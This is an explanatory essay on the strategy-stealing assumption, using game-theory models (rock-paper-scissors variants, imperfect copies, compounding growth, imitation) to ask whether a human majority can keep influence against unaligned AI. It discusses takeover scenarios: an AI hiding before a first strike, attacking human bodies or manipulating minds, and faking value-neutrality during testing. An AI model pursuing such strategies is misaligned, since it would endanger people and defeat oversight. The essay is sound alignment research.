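| Failure | Sense it mainly breaks | What the human coalition lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (1) | Findable | A way to build capable AI that serves its members |
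| Simple goals unite people more easily (9) | Findable | A joint plan that its members can settle on |
| Some values are easier to argue for (6) | Possible | An equally persuasive case for its own values |
| Human bodies are fragile (4) | Acceptable | Willingness to use methods that would kill its own members |
| Human minds are open to manipulation (5) | Acceptable | Willingness to cut people off from the outside world |
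| Bargaining depends on values (7) | Acceptable | Willingness to carry out certain threats |
| Recklessness pays (8) | Acceptable | Willingness to run a risk of extinction |
| People have other preferences (11) | Acceptable | Willingness to give up everything else for influence |

Alignment is like the safe. There may well be a program that would make an AI both highly capable and faithful to its users, and people could physically type it in, but they do not know which program it is.

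In several failures, the two sides' actions differ in more than one sense. Human fragility also affects what is possible, since no pathogen can infect an AI in return. Coordination is partly a matter of acceptance, because members may understand a joint plan and still refuse their part in it. Asymmetric persuasion counts as a limit on what is possible only if no equally convincing argument exists. If one exists and the coalition has failed to think of it, the argument is possible but not findable.

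Threats and recklessness would be a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption even if both sides had the same actions and were equally willing to use them. Threats and reckless actions can destroy part of what the sides are competing for, whereas Taylor's theorem assumes the total is fixed.

Five of the eight failures mainly concern acceptance, meaning whether people are willing to take an action. To close such a gap, a more capable aligned AI would have to find a different action that gains as much and that people will accept, or a way to stop the rival from taking the original one. Making the original action possible or easier to find would not be enough.

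Value drift over generations, the second failure on Christiano's list, is mainly about who holds the influence. People pass their influence on to successors whose values may differ from theirs, while an AI might keep its goals unchanged. A human coalition could match every action an AI took to gain resources, and its successors could still use those resources for ends the founders would have rejected. A difference in available actions plays a smaller part, because an AI may be able to make exact copies of itself, which people cannot do.

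The third failure is that institutions may not serve the people they are supposed to serve. This overlaps with the alignment problem where people do not know how to build an institution that pursues a hard-to-check goal. But a government or company can also have every action it needs and use them for the wrong ends, in which case it is a mistake to count its resources as part of the human coalition's 99%.

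The tenth failure involves simulations. If many civilisations like ours are simulated, much of their impact might come from how those simulations turn out, and not from the resources they gather in space. Resources would then no longer be a good measure of influence, so two sides with the same means of gathering them could still differ in their long-run impact.

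## How much a missing action costs

An unaligned AI may have an action that the human coalition lacks and still gain very little from it. How much the coalition loses depends on what the action does, what the coalition can do instead, and how long it lacks the action. In small games, one can calculate the loss exactly.

### Rock-paper-scissors without scissors

Suppose rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the two players' scores always add up to 1. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 1/2 whatever the opponent does. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* gives the same solution but scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, which makes the average 0.

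Now suppose one player can't play scissors, while the opponent can still play all three moves and knows about the restriction. The restricted player's scores are then as follows.

| Restricted player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The opponent no longer has a reason to play rock, because paper does better against both of the restricted player's moves. If the restricted player plays rock with probability p, their average score is (1 − p)/2 against paper and p against scissors. Raising p lowers the first score and raises the second, so the best average they can guarantee is 1/3, at p = 1/3, where the two scores are equal. The opponent can prevent a higher average by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third.

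Losing scissors therefore cuts the restricted player's share from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the opponent's to 2/3. Even getting 1/3 requires the right mix of rock and paper. A player who chose between them with a fair coin would average only 1/4 against an opponent who always played paper. But if the opponent hasn't noticed that scissors is missing and still picks all three moves equally often, the restricted player still averages 1/2 with any strategy.

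Limiting how often a player can use a move can do far less damage than removing the move. Spiro, Surya and Zeng, in *Semi-Restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors*, studied a match of 3n rounds in which one player must use each move exactly n times and the other plays freely. Janson, in *On Semi-Restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors*, calculated that in long matches the free player finishes ahead by about 1.466√n points on average, counting wins minus losses. Over 300 rounds, that is about 15 points. A player with no scissors would lose the same match by an average of 100 points, or a third of a point per round. Over 30,000 rounds, the margins are about 147 and 10,000 points.

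The player loses so little under this ration because it matches how often an unrestricted player would choose each move. The opponent gains only by counting the moves that are left. If the ration allowed scissors in only one round out of a hundred, the player would lose nearly as much as under a ban.

### Actions that nobody would miss

Some people play the game with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors lose by falling into the well, but paper wins by covering it. This makes rock redundant, because rock and the well both beat scissors and lose to paper, but the well also beats rock. Game theorists say that the well dominates rock, meaning that it does no worse than rock against any move and better against some.

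With all four moves, a player can secure 1/2 by choosing paper, scissors and the well equally often. A player without rock can still secure 1/2 this way. The other losses in the table reduce what the player can secure, assuming the opponent has all four moves and knows what the player is missing.

| Moves the player lacks | Average score the player can secure |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| rock | 1/2 |
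| well | 4/9 |
| scissors | 1/3 |
| rock and well | 1/3 |

Losing the well lowers a player's expected score by only 1/18, because rock can partly replace it. If the player loses rock too, the total loss triples to 1/6. Rock is useful only to a player who doesn't have the well, so we can't calculate the loss from several missing actions by adding up the loss from each one alone.

The game in which only the opponent can play well most resembles the worry about AI. The opponent's new move beats two of the three old ones, but paper beats it, so the player without it loses little. If the new move beat everything, that player would get nothing.

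In any two-player game with a fixed total payoff and a finite number of actions, a strategy is optimal if it secures the highest average payoff that the player can guarantee. Losing an action lowers that payoff only if every optimal strategy uses the action. If some optimal strategy never uses it, the player can still follow that strategy and secure as much as before.

The number of actions a player has left is a poor guide to how much the missing ones reduce its payoff. Suppose a player's only action in the original game is to roll a die that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. That player secures 1/2, whereas a player who can choose freely between rock and paper secures only 1/3.

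The mathematicians David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker proposed simplifying games by combining several actions into one that chooses among them with fixed probabilities. Liu (2017), in *A Note on Gale, Kuhn, and Tucker's Reductions of Zero-Sum Games*, showed that finding suitable probabilities depends on the optimal strategies of the original game. A side may therefore have to solve the full game before it can safely simplify its options.

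### When an extra action can hurt

In a two-player game with a fixed total, an extra action never hurts its owner. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* proves for payoff tables with any number of rows and columns. By this theorem, every such game has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding, even if the players have different numbers of actions.

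A player who gains an action can ignore it and follow the old strategy. The opponent has the same possible replies as before, so the old strategy still guarantees the same payoff, and the value of the game to the player who gained the action can't fall. By the same reasoning, a player's value can't rise if only the opponent gains an action.

This rule can fail with three parties, even if the total is fixed. Suppose two human groups would each hold 40% of all influence and an AI would hold 20%, but then each group gains the ability to raid the other. A raid takes 15 percentage points from the victim, of which the raider gets 10 and the AI gets 5. Raiding gains a group 10 points whatever the other group does, so each has a reason to raid. If both do, each ends up with 35% and the AI has 30%. The two groups together lose 10 points because they have an extra action, which they would not use if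 they decided as a single coalition.

The rule can also fail between two parties if the total is not fixed. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, so a seller who knows about the bet can get at most $16,000. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. This works because both parties lose the benefit of a sale if they fail to agree, whereas in a fixed-total game whatever one player lost the other would gain.

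A coalition can therefore count on extra actions being harmless only if its members act together and the total is fixed.

### Tossing a coin for the roles

Tuyls and colleagues describe a construction that assigns roles at random. It would even out the game with the missing scissors, since each player would expect (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/2 before learning their role. The same holds for any fixed-total game, because the two roles' payoffs always add up to the total and so average half of it.

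*The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) describes two ways of making games symmetric, both published in 1950. George Brown and von Neumann's method adds the payoffs from the two roles, which is equivalent to assigning the roles by coin toss and doubling the expected payoff. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker's method instead lets each player choose a role, or a third action that wins a point against one role and loses a point to the other. Two players who choose the same role draw.

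Mathematicians use such constructions to carry results about symmetric games over to other games. For example, George Dantzig used a symmetric game in 1951 to solve linear programs, which are problems of getting the most out of limited resources. Each linear program is paired with a second one, called its dual, and in Dantzig's game each player handles both. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) calls this unsatisfactory because the players lack the distinct roles one would expect in a zero-sum game.

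None of these constructions helps a side that already knows its role, and people and AI systems already know theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows they won't have scissors has an expected payoff of 1/3, even if tossing a coin to assign the roles would have been fair.

### Imperfect copies

The bound below shows how badly humans can copy an AI and still keep most of the total when the roles are fixed and unequal. The bound is new and unpublished; Taylor's theorem assumes perfect copies.

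As in Taylor's proof, divide the human majority into k − 1 blocks, each the same size as the AI's side. Let a be the AI's expected share, and suppose each block gets at least a fraction L of that share, where L is between 0 and 1. If L = 0.5, for instance, every block gets at least half as much as the AI.

1. Each block gets at least L × a, so the blocks together get at least L(k − 1)a.
2. The AI and the blocks can't have more than the whole total, so a + L(k − 1)a ≤ 1.
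3. The AI's share is therefore at most 1/(1 + L(k − 1)).
4. The rest goes to the humans, who keep at least L(k − 1)/(1 + L(k − 1)).

With perfect copies, L is 1 and the bound is Taylor's (k − 1)/k. Taylor's proof uses symmetry to show that L is 1, whereas the bound here relies on an assumption about L. In the game with the missing scissors, each side has one block, so k = 2. The restricted player gets half as much as the opponent, so the bound is 0.5/1.5, which is exactly 1/3.

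| Fraction L | Humans start with 99% (k = 100) | 90% (k = 10) | Two-thirds (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 47% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 2% |

A human majority of 99% keeps 91% of the total even if it copies the AI so badly that each human group gains only a tenth as much as the AI does (L = 0.1). It risks losing its majority only if L falls to about 0.01. A two-thirds majority has much less margin, since it is guaranteed only half the total at L = 0.5.

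The bound also holds if L is an average over the blocks. It is the same whether all 99 groups do half as well as the AI by copying it, or half of them copy it perfectly and the rest get nothing.

L is hard to estimate. The derivation does not determine its value, and an estimate from a contest between two parties may not apply to one between a hundred. L must also describe the blocks' shares at the end, after the AI has responded to whatever they do, so a missing action that looks minor at the start could still make L very small.

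This can happen when human groups adopt a new method later than the AI does. Suppose the method doubles a party's resources every year, nobody's resources grow without it, and the humans adopt it a year late. They then stay a factor of two behind, so L is 0.5 and they keep 98%. If they adopt it seven years late, they are a factor of 128 behind and keep only 44%. The handicap is one-time, because the gap stops widening once the humans adopt the method.

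### Handicaps that compound

In other cases the gap never stops widening. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investors, one who doubles their money every year and one who triples it. In the long run, the second investor owns almost all the money.

If humans are the slower investor and start with a lead of 99 to 1, the ratio of human to AI resources after t years is 99 × (2/3)ᵗ to 1. Humans have 93% of the total after five years and 53% after eleven. They lose their lead in the twelfth year. After twenty years they have 3%, although their resources have grown about a millionfold.

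A bigger head start doesn't help much. With a lead of R to 1, the time until the sides are equal is log R divided by log(3/2), where 3/2 is the ratio between the two growth factors. Squaring the lead only doubles the time, so if the lead were 9,801 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, it would be gone in the twenty-third year. The difference in growth rates matters far more. If humans grew by 3% a year and the AI by 4%, a lead of 99 to 1 would last about 475 years.

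The loss also depends on when growth ends. If everyone stops growing after T years, because nothing is left to claim or the parties make a binding agreement, the humans in effect have a one-time handicap with L = (2/3)ᵀ. If the humans double their resources each year for five years while the AI coalition triples its own, L is about 0.13, and the bound for imperfect copies gives the same 93%.

A lasting handicap could come from values rather than skill. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that good values may be inherently uncompetitive against "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake, even if technical alignment is solved. If that is right, people who spend part of their resources on what they care about would grow more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything, and better AI systems would not remove this handicap. They would fall behind faster the more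 they spent, but the gap would matter only if growth continued long enough.

### Actions that end the contest

Some actions would make the size of a lead almost irrelevant. Suppose that each year the AI has a 1% chance of eliminating the human side and taking everything, for example by attacking people's bodies, and that humans have no comparable action. The humans' chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If they hold 99% of resources for as long as they survive, their expected share at that point is also about 60%, which averages a 60% chance of keeping almost everything and a 40% chance of having nothing.

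The table below compares the three kinds of gap for two head starts. The one-time handicap is L = 0.5, the growth handicap is doubling while the other side triples, and the decisive action has a 1% chance of success each year.

| Gap | Start with 99%: after 20 years | After 50 years | Start with 99.99%: after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time handicap | 98% | 98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
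| Growth handicap | 3% | almost 0% | 75% | almost 0% |
| Decisive action | 81% | 60% | 82% | 60% |

A larger lead protects humans against a one-time handicap and gives them more time against a growth handicap, but it gives them almost no protection against a decisive action. In the bound for imperfect copies, L is no longer fixed. It falls about as fast as k rises, because dividing a larger majority into more blocks gives each block a smaller part of the same 60%.

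A larger lead would matter if the coalition could use it to lower the yearly risk. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise the humans' expected share after 50 years from 60% to 77%. Increasing their share of resources from 99% to 99.99%, with the risk unchanged, would add less than one percentage point.

A decisive action is also much less dangerous to a majority that has it too. Suppose each of the 99 human groups had the same yearly chance of eliminating the AI as the AI had of eliminating all of them. If the first success ended the contest and ties were broken at random, a human group would win 99 times out of 100. Humans' expected share would return to 99%, as long as each group targeted only the AI and could strike it without harming the other groups.

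## Strategies humans cannot find, understand or carry out

An AI system that is better than people at research and planning might gain influence in ways that they would not think of or could not carry out. Whether this gives it an advantage over the human coalition depends on how good the coalition's own AI systems are and whether people can safely let them act on plans that no human understands.

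### Conceiving and executing

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes two ways humans could fail to copy an AI's strategy. They might be unable to work out the strategy, because it is too complex for them or because the AI hides it, as hedge funds guard their trading methods. Or they might know the strategy but be unable to carry it out, as an unaided Go player cannot perform AlphaGo's search.

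A detailed enough description of the strategy closes the second gap, just as the competitor's code and data would close it for the hedge fund without competent engineers. The essay therefore treats coming up with the strategy as the main obstacle.

The most detailed description of an AI's strategy would be the AI's own code, but copying it would not help people the way copying a hedge fund's trading program would. A trading program makes money for whoever owns the account. An unaligned AI's code produces behaviour that serves the AI's goal, so running a copy would create a second unaligned AI. People need a description of the method without the goal. The essay suggests looking for one through interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems.

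*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) considers the extreme case in which people can read an AI's strategy and respond perfectly, while the AI cannot predict theirs. It proves that no AI can be superhuman under these conditions, if being superhuman requires, among other things, that no person ever outperforms the AI in any game of a certain class. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and the total payoff grows each time someone continues. An AI that stopped at once would earn less than ordinary people do in experiments, so it would not count as superhuman. If the AI is willing to continue, a person who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and outperform it.

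This result does little to close the gap in practice. The proof assumes that people can work out the best reply to a program they have read, which they may be unable to do with a very capable AI. An AI could also lose this game and still win every contest that matters for influence.

### Letting an aligned AI do the copying

The usual reply to both gaps is Christiano's argument that an aligned AI can copy the strategy by using an equally good procedure for finding plans. If the unaligned AI would discover certain facts about acquiring influence, the aligned AI should discover and use them too, or find others that are equally useful.

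This reply assumes that aligned AI is about as capable as unaligned AI. Researchers call any shortfall the alignment tax, meaning the capability, speed or money that someone gives up to make an AI system act for its principals. The first and most important way Christiano says the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that nobody solves alignment. In that case, the tax is so high that no very capable system serves people at all.

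A tax could arise because some skills are easier to train than others. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* imagines a list of everything that AI systems can do and how well they can do it. By default, they might be much worse at "do what humans want" than at "convince humans you did what they wanted". On this view, alignment research tries to improve the abilities that serve people relative to the ones that don't.

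How much influence humans lose to a tax depends on its form. Suppose an aligned system needs twice as much computing power as an unaligned one to do the same work. If influence grows in proportion to useful work, each human group gets half as much as an AI with equal resources. Under the bound for imperfect copies, humans who started with 99% of influence would still have 98%. But a tax that slowed their growth every year would compound and could eventually leave them with almost no influence.

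The tax also affects how many people stay in the human coalition. A company that can make more money with a risky system has a reason to use it, and the resources it hands over to that system then count towards the unaligned side. The essay compares this with climate policy, where governments can forbid pollution and engineers can make it cheaper not to pollute. If aligned systems were about as profitable as unaligned ones, most people would choose the aligned ones, and the few who didn't couldn't outgrow everyone else.

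### One AI serving many goals

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger (2019), another alignment researcher, applies the idea of strategy-stealing to a single AI system. He asks what would happen if many copies of the system served people with different values. The system is value-neutral if it helps all of those values equally. If everyone used a value-neutral system, they would keep the shares of influence they started with.

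Dai pointed out that Hubinger had been switching between this idea and Christiano's, which is about whether one's AI can match the other agents in the world. Hubinger agreed that the two are distinct. He had treated them as one because he expected most early advanced systems to be near-copies of each other, so the agents in the world would largely be the same AI working for different people.

Hubinger (2020) worries in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* that a system could be aligned but not value-neutral. He gives the example of an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Profit is easier to measure than the state of the world, and current training methods work better for goals that are easy to measure. If the AI is therefore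 much better at making money, Pichai may give it more and more power for that purpose without noticing that his other aims are losing out. Even if he did notice, competition from companies with similar systems might leave him little choice.

Hubinger measures how well a system pursues a goal by comparing it with random choice. All possible actions are ranked by how well they serve the goal, and q is the fraction at which picking at random from the top q does as well as the system. The system's optimization power for that goal is −log₂ q bits. Matching a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 actions corresponds to 10 bits, and matching one from the best 1 in about a million corresponds to 20.

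A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have similar optimization power across all the goals people might want to give them. Hubinger measures this by the standard deviation of optimization power across those goals, which should be small. If a method gave Pichai 20 bits of optimization power for profit and 10 bits for the state of the world, the standard deviation would be 5 bits. Because the measure uses rankings, a goal that is hard for everyone does not by itself make the method look biased.

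Hubinger's 2019 version instead compared how much the system advanced each goal relative to doing nothing. A commenter noted that this fails if the list of goals includes both paperclips and perpetual motion machines. Any good optimizer can make more paperclips, but none can build a perpetual motion machine, so every optimizer would look biased. The later definition needs a special condition to exclude such goals, because all actions are equally useless for building perpetual motion machines and so can't be ranked.

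Value-neutrality might also help with strategies that people cannot understand. Hubinger expects that, to stay competitive, an AI will need some strategies that are hard to justify to its overseer. He proposes splitting the AI into a part that contains its goal and a part that searches for ways to achieve goals. If the overseer could verify that the search does not favour some goals over others, the AI could use the strategies it found without justifying each one.

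People would need this same separation of method from goal to copy an unaligned AI safely, and it may not be possible. One critic in the discussion did not expect optimization and objectives to separate cleanly, and was unsure whether "value-neutral optimization" makes sense without specifying the environment. Another warned that a deceptive AI could make itself look neutral during testing. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the AI's internal algorithm, not its output, but he accepted that an AI that plans ahead could still cheat.

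### When the user cannot follow the plan

Even a highly capable aligned AI might fail to use its abilities if it defers to its user. Christiano hoped to build AI that is corrigible, meaning roughly that it keeps its user informed and in control and lets itself be corrected. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that such an AI inherits its user's mistakes. A human user will make many errors that an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI that defers to the user will do worse than one that pursues the user's true goals with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs could exploit those errors. For example, if the user doesn't understand a subtle strategy, the AI cannot use it.

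Dai gave the example of resources whose value the user doesn't see, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano answered that the user only has to recognise that other agents are probably gathering more useful resources. An AI serving that user would then do better, by the user's own standards, to gather the same resources.

Dai thought this abstract knowledge might not be enough. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program knows that the program is getting into better positions, but does not know where to move in response. Their only hope is to let a chess program of their own make every move to win, whatever they think of its choices. A chess player can give the program a clear definition of winning, but people have no such definition for the long-run future.

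Christiano's main reply was that he imagined the AI deferring to an instruction like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", or simply "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company". An AI with that kind of instruction can choose means that the user would never have thought of.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing one bug without causing others. He suspected the argument relied on narrow preferences to show the AI was safe and on broad ones to show it was competitive.

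Christiano said that the narrow examples described steps in training, which were never meant to produce an AI more capable than its overseer. The finished AI would learn from a still smarter system, whose judgements about resources would reflect everything unaligned AIs know. The finished AI would follow the user's preferences on reflection, meaning roughly what the user would want after thinking the matter through properly. He argued that deference has to work this way because users often can't tell whether they are in control, so their wish to be in control must mean more than a wish to feel in control.

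Another commenter, Issa Rice, tried to clarify the disagreement by listing six ways a preference might be "short-term" or "long-term". One of them distinguished plans that people can understand from plans that they can only evaluate. As Dai refined it, a person understands a plan if they grasp the reasons for it in their own head, perhaps after an AI has explained them. They can evaluate a plan if they can take part in a procedure that scores it, even if they never grasp the whole plan.

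Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be hopeless, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and check the result, without knowing how someone found them. There is no comparable check for a plan for gaining influence that will take decades to work. If there were, a human coalition could safely use strategies far beyond its understanding. Without one, the coalition would have to rely on other AI systems to judge the plan, so its confidence in the plan would depend on its reasons for trusting those systems.

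Dai took Christiano to mean that the AI should choose actions it could explain well enough for a hypothetical human, perhaps assisted by other AIs, to approve. Christiano said he didn't define the two terms that way. He thought that asking people assisted by AIs might be a good way to find out what users really want, but he treated this as a hypothesis. He used "preferences on reflection" to mean the user's actual preferences, and he acknowledged that any particular process of reflection might get them wrong. For example, a person's reflective self might turn out to be selfish and have values opposed to the person's current ones.

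Rice was also puzzled by Christiano's claim that users would rarely be unhappy with an AI that satisfied their preferences on reflection. Reflection is meant to change one's mind, so a user who hasn't done the reflecting may well object to what the AI does. The AI must then either give up the strategy or go ahead despite the objection, in which case it is hard to call it deferential.

Dai asked exactly what a human and an AI do together when they "steal" a strategy, and how the user stays in control without falling behind. Christiano's replies explain what the AI should aim at, but don't describe a procedure that would let it pursue that aim as effectively as an unaligned AI pursues its own. They also don't explain how users could distinguish an AI that correctly predicts their reflective preferences from one that has only learned to sound as if it does.

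### Copying after the fact

The strategy-stealing argument is only that an equally good strategy exists for humans, who would have to use it from the start. If they waited and copied whatever worked for the AI, they would always be at least one move behind, so they have to judge plans in advance.

Humans who copy an AI's strategy one move late will lose if the first move decides the contest. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that a hostile AI with 1% of resources would hide from those who held the other 99%, then try to wipe out humanity in a first strike. If the strike succeeded, nobody would be left to copy it. Humans with overwhelming force could destroy the AI first, but only if they knew it existed.

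Imitation does surprisingly well in long contests with smaller stakes. In an earlier experiment, the economists Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper and a colleague had people play against computer programs in a simulated market with two firms. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied the action of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round.

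Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper explain why in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010). They consider a symmetric two-player game that repeats forever. One player, the imitator, copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. They assume a worst-case opponent, who has unlimited foresight, knows the imitator's rule and starting action, and wants only to maximize the total gap between its own payoffs and the imitator's.

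In the game of chicken, even this opponent can gain only a small lead over an imitator. Each driver swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. When the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight and take a lead of 3 points. The imitator then goes straight from the next round on, so the opponent can never increase the lead.

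In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an imitator can lose every round. If it starts with rock, the opponent plays paper, then scissors against the copied paper, then rock against the copied scissors, and so on. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with a finite number of actions, the opponent's total lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a cycle of this kind. A cycle is a set of actions in which each action earns a lower payoff than some other action in the set when the two are played against each other.

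An AI that could find a cycle of strategies, each of which beats the one before it, would defeat an imitator in the long run even if humans could use the same strategies. Several games that resemble struggles over influence have no such cycle. They include certain arms races, and contests in which two sides spend money to win a prize and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending.

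The theorem also assumes that both sides have the same actions with the same payoffs, so it does not cover a strategy that humans cannot carry out. Nor does it cover a secret strategy, because the imitator must see what the opponent did and how well it worked. Even when all the conditions hold, the strongest guarantee is only that the imitator's total loss will not exceed the largest possible loss in one round, which is no protection if a side can lose everything in a single round.

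With more than two players, imitation can fail even in ordinary markets. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, three firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price equals 100 minus total output. Two of the firms work together against the third, which imitates.

| Round | Imitator makes | Partner A makes | Partner B makes | Price | Profits (imitator, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
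| 1 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 0, 1,012.5, 1,012.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 0 | 68 | 9.5 | −11.25, 0, −34 |

In the first round, the partners share a monopoly profit, so the imitator copies their output. One partner then produces so much that the price falls below cost, while the other produces nothing and avoids a loss. The imitator copies the firm that did best, so it stops producing and the cycle starts again. The partners can repeat this forever, taking turns to bear the small loss. In Christiano's example with a hundred parties, an AI that found human partners might be able to exploit imitators in a similar way.

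If the rule were changed slightly so that the imitator also copied after a tie, an opponent could exploit it in a market where the cheaper of two firms makes all the sales. Starting with both prices equal to cost, the opponent would raise its price and sell nothing, so both firms would tie at zero profit. The imitator would then copy the higher price. The opponent could undercut it round after round until the price was back at cost, then repeat the cycle.

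### How fast capabilities spread

The gap between open-weight and closed AI models gives some idea of how long it takes to catch up with the most capable developers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it, whereas people can use a closed model only on its owner's terms. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

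Individual models vary around that average. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 the same week. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap.

The gap is not shrinking. Epoch AI had previously put it at three months and about 7 points, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described it as slightly wider than in October 2025. It also varies by task. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may have run open models through outside services that degrade their performance,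 which would exaggerate the gap.

These figures suggest that, so far, a lead in general capability has lasted months rather than decades. They do not measure the alignment tax, because open and closed models differ mainly in who built them and with what resources, not in how faithfully they serve people. The value of a lead depends on how fast its holder can use it to grow. The table applies the earlier model of late adoption, in which humans start with 99% of resources and only an AI can use a new method of growth until they catch up. The eight-month lag is double Epoch AI's estimate.

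| AI's resources double every | Humans' final share after a 4-month lag | After an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| year | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 4 months | 98% | 96% |
| month | 86% | 28% |
| week | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A few months' delay would hardly matter at the growth rates of ordinary businesses. It would matter a great deal if AI systems made growth much faster, unless they also shortened the delay. The model also assumes that humans eventually get the method. Open models catch up because their developers want the same capabilities and can learn from published research and from the closed models themselves. An unaligned AI that kept its methods secret would offer no such help.

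## Human bodies and minds as targets

Even if the human coalition's AI systems were as capable as an unaligned AI, they would also have to keep people alive. People need clean air, water and food, and a disease can kill them without damaging any computers. An unaligned AI needs chips, electricity and, for most purposes, a network connection. Each side can attack what the other needs, but the attacks may differ greatly in the resources they take and the damage they do. Christiano lists this as the fourth way the assumption could fail.

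The fifth concerns human minds. An aligned AI takes its goals from what some person or group wants, so an attacker can undermine it without defeating the AI itself. If the attacker kills the person, the AI has to guess what they would have wanted. If the attacker changes the person's mind, the AI may help with the attacker's plan while still doing what the person wants. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this weakness, because its goal would stay the same even if every human it had dealt with died.

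An aligned AI could record its user's wishes and follow them after the user's death, much as an executor follows a will. That would preserve some of the user's influence but not its flexibility, since nobody would be left to decide how to use it.

### What each side needs to survive

At present, an AI that killed everyone would also seriously harm itself, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. This would change if AI systems had enough robots to do that work. The table compares the effects of several losses.

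| What an attacker removes | Effect on people | Effect on an AI that relies on human workers | Effect on an AI with its own robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air or crops | They die | It loses its workforce | Little |
| Electricity | They lose water pumps, hospitals and their own AI systems | It stops | It stops until the robots restore power |
| Supply of new chips | Their own AI systems run down over the years | It runs down over the years | Little, if the robots can run chip factories |
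| One city or data centre | Everyone there dies | It loses computing power but can restart from copies | The same |

An AI that relies on human workers has a reason to keep many people alive. But it doesn't have that reason to spare people whose work it doesn't need, and relying on workers doesn't stop it from taking control. Once robots can do all the work, the AI no longer has this reason to keep anyone alive, and people are still vulnerable because they need air to breathe.

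The obvious counterattack for the human coalition is to cut off the AI's electricity or network access. But a broad attack would also disable the coalition's own AI systems, which run on the same kinds of chips and often on the same grid. A narrow attack requires knowing where the AI is, and an AI, unlike a person, may have copies of itself on rented or stolen machines in many countries.

Past wars between humans are a poor guide to such a conflict. One participant in a forum debate on AI and war pointed out that a human victor nearly always hopes to live in the world that remains. An AI with its own robots might not care whether the Earth stayed habitable. Another participant accepted this but still thought it useful to compare attack with defence. For example, one would judge the danger from nuclear weapons by asking when people can stop an AI from seizing control of the weapons.

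### One weakness or all of them

Defenders cannot protect people from a pathogen by copying the attacker and releasing one themselves. They need a different strategy, but Chris van Merwijk argues in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* that it takes much the same abilities. He claims that AI systems can protect people indefinitely only if they could do all the damage that the attacking AI could do with the same resources. The defending systems may need these abilities at a higher or lower level than the attacker, and may need others as well. If he is right, people can't rely on weak AI systems to defend them against strong ones.

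His main reason is that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge of how the world works. Criminal hackers and security specialists both study computer systems and their weaknesses, and members of either group could do the other's work if their motives changed. A commenter objected that very few people on either side understand computer systems comprehensively. Van Merwijk answered that hackers and specialists need to understand only the level they work at. He presented the thesis as roughly right and said he had not argued for it in detail.

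Even when both sides have the same knowledge, defending may be harder than attacking. Van Merwijk writes that an attacker has to find and exploit one weakness, while a defender has to find and defend all of them. The attacker also has the advantage of studying the defences before choosing where to strike, whereas in Taylor's model everyone acts at once.

Suppose that a human coalition starts with 99 times the AI's resources, and that there are four unrelated ways to attack people, each of which takes 30 times the AI's resources to block. The humans can block three of them with 90 times the AI's resources, but blocking all four would take 120 times. The AI can then put everything it has into the method they left open.

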